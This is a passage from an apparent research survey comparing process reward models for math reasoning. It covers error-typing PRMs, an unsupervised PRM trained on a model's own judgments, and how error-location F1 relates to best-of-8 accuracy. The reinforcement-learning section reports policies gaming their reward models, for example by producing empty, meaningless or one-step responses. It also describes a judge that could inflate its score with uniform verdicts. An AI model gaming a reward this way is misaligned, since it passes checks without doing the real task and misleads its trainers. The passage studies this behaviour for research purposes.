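This gave an F1 of 53.0%, compared with 28.9% for Math-Shepherd's own step labels on the same base model. But in best-of-N on MATH500, it did only about as well as PRMs trained on step labels. The F1 gain also didn't grow steadily with more training data. F1 was 49.1% with 20% of the data but only 41.7% with 40%.

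### Predicting the type of error first

Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, change both the labels and what the PRM predicts. Their PathFinder-PRM processes each step in two passes. The first predicts whether the step contains a mathematical error and whether it is inconsistent with the problem or earlier steps. The second takes these two predictions as input and predicts the reward.

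A step gets a positive reward label only if it is both free of errors and useful, so the label combines correctness with something like progress. In PRM800K, steps rated +1 are positive on all three labels. Steps rated 0 count as mathematically sound and consistent but get a negative reward label. For steps rated −1, Pala and colleagues used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to identify the kind of error and discarded samples in which it found none. They also added about 55,000 solutions with rollout labels, again keeping only those that agreed with the model's judgments.

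The full PRM reached an F1 of 69.5%. A version trained only on the PRM800K part reached 65.2%, which is 8.7 points above Zhang and colleagues' PRM800K model, which started from the same base model. When Pala and colleagues removed the first pass from the PRM800K-only version and predicted the reward directly, F1 fell by only 0.3 points, to 64.9%. Nearly all of the gain over the earlier model must therefore come from other changes, such as the judge's screening of the human labels, the treatment of 0 ratings or the training setup.

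With the added rollout data, the first pass mattered more, and removing it lowered F1 by 1.9 points. Merging the two kinds of error into one lowered F1 by 2.5 points. Adding the judge-screened rollouts raised F1 by 4.3 points, but increasing their number from roughly 50,000 to 200,000 lowered it slightly.

Pala and colleagues used the PRM to guide the kind of step-by-step search that Zhang and colleagues had tried, with eight candidates per step, and didn't test best-of-N. PathFinder-PRM averaged 48.3% over six benchmarks, compared with 46.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 48.0% for majority voting. The figures for the other methods come from another paper, and those for College MATH don't look comparable. PathFinder-PRM scored 55.0% on that benchmark, while the same table gives 47.5% for the chance that at least one of eight complete attempts is right. Without College MATH, PathFinder-PRM drops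 from first to last of the three, averaging 46.9%, compared with 48.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 49.4% for majority voting.

The internal comparisons avoid this issue but depend on very few problems. Removing the separate error types lowered the search average by 2.9 points, and nearly all of that drop comes from two AIME problems and four problems from AMC23, another small competition set. The two versions score about the same on the four larger benchmarks.

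### A language model's own judgement as the only label

Gadetsky and colleagues go furthest in removing outside labels. Their unsupervised PRM (uPRM) uses no human labels, rollouts or final answers. It learns from the probabilities that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct assigns to "+" and "−" after each step. If p_t is the probability of "+" after step t, the score for a first error at step j is

S(j) = log(1 − p_j) + log p_1 + … + log p_(j−1).

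For a solution with no error, the score is the sum of log p_t over all the steps. Suppose p_t is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for the three steps of a solution. An error at step 3 then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.50, compared with 0.22 for no error, 0.18 for an error at step 2 and 0.10 for an error at step 1.

A model judges solutions poorly when it scores them one at a time. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore put about 13 solutions into one prompt, each with a proposed error position, so that the earlier solutions act as examples for the later ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train a copy of the same model to propose positions that give the whole set a high score. The model could get a high score by giving every solution the same verdict, so they penalise sets in which more than about three quarters of the verdicts are "error in the first step" or "no error".

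Averaged over the four ProcessBench subsets, uPRM has an F1 of 48.4%, compared with 37.2% for the same model scoring solutions separately. The 11-point gain comes from joint scoring and training, not from a more skilled judge. However, uPRM's base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, scored 52.2% in Sun, Liu and colleagues' results when prompted as a critic with majority voting over its verdicts.

In best-of-8, uPRM averaged 60.1% on three benchmarks. A control PRM with the same design but trained on PRM800K's human labels averaged 60.0%, and eight other PRMs ranged from 60.0% to 60.8%. Among those eight, the public Math-Shepherd model averaged 60.4% with an F1 of 31.5%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averaged 60.6% with an F1 of 73.5%. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a PRM can be useful without locating errors perfectly.

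The test may understate how much locating errors can help, because it scored every solution by its last step. Zhang and colleagues had found that this was the worst of three scoring rules for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. With the 7B policy, it did 1.5 points worse than multiplying the step scores.

The difference between human labels and uPRM's own labels was much larger in reinforcement learning. When the control PRM, which was trained on human labels, was the only source of reward, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 updates. With uPRM, training finished and the model reached 82.9% on MATH500, compared with 80.1% when it was trained on checks of final answers. With a general-purpose 7B policy, both PRMs eventually failed. The control began rewarding empty or meaningless responses after about 30 updates, and uPRM began rewarding solutions that stopped after one step after about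 100. Gadetsky and colleagues could not fully explain why uPRM was harder to exploit, and how well it locates errors does not obviously explain it.

### How much error location adds to answer selection

Three teams tested the same two PRMs, Zhang and colleagues' PRM800K model and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's F1 is 17.0 points higher. The table shows how much the two models differ in best-of-8 performance, although the benchmarks and scoring rules vary between teams.

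| Study | Policy | PRM800K | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.9 | 67.6 | +2.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 69.4 | 69.9 | +0.5 |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.3 | 70.1 | +0.8 |
| Ding and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.3 | 55.4 | −0.9 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 60.4 | 60.6 | +0.2 |

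The team that built both models reported the largest gain, but the scoring rule and choice of benchmarks could explain its size. The only loss occurred with the only policy outside the Qwen family. Both PRMs have a Qwen base, but Qwen models also wrote the training solutions for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whereas GPT-4 wrote those in PRM800K. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's extra skill at locating errors may therefore transfer less well to solutions from another model family.

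Ding and colleagues report F1 and average best-of-8 accuracy for ten PRMs, using a Qwen policy and a Llama policy. The correlation between F1 and best-of-8 accuracy is 0.80 with the Qwen policy and 0.34 with the Llama policy. With either policy, PRMs that score ten points higher on F1 average about 0.3 points more in best-of-8 accuracy. Even this small difference may not be due to error location alone, because PRMs with a high F1 often also had more data or a better judge. The two PRMs with the highest best-of-8 accuracy under the Llama policy, from Skywork and the EurusPRM project, have F1 scores of only 42.1% and 31.3%.

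Xie and colleagues found much larger gains. They improved the labels while keeping the solutions and base model fixed, and scored each solution by its average step score. The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks for four general-purpose Qwen2.5 policies. A greedy solution is a single attempt generated by always choosing the policy's most probable next token.

| Policy | One greedy solution | Majority vote | Raw rollouts | Checked by judge | Relabelled |
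|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 59.8 | 66.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 65.4 |
| 7B | 68.8 | 72.1 | 70.1 | 71.2 | 73.0 |
| 14B | 72.7 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 75.9 |
| 32B | 77.9 | 75.1 | 69.7 | 75.1 | 76.5 |

The 27-point rise in F1 raised best-of-8 scores by 2.9 to 6.8 points, or roughly 1 to 2.5 points for every ten points of F1. But the PRM trained on raw rollouts was a very poor selector, trailing the majority vote with every policy and doing worse than a single greedy solution with the two largest. Most of the gain therefore went into catching up with the majority vote. The final PRM was 0.9 points below the vote with the smallest policy and 0.1 to 1.4 points above it with the others. It still did worse than a single greedy solution with the 32B policy.
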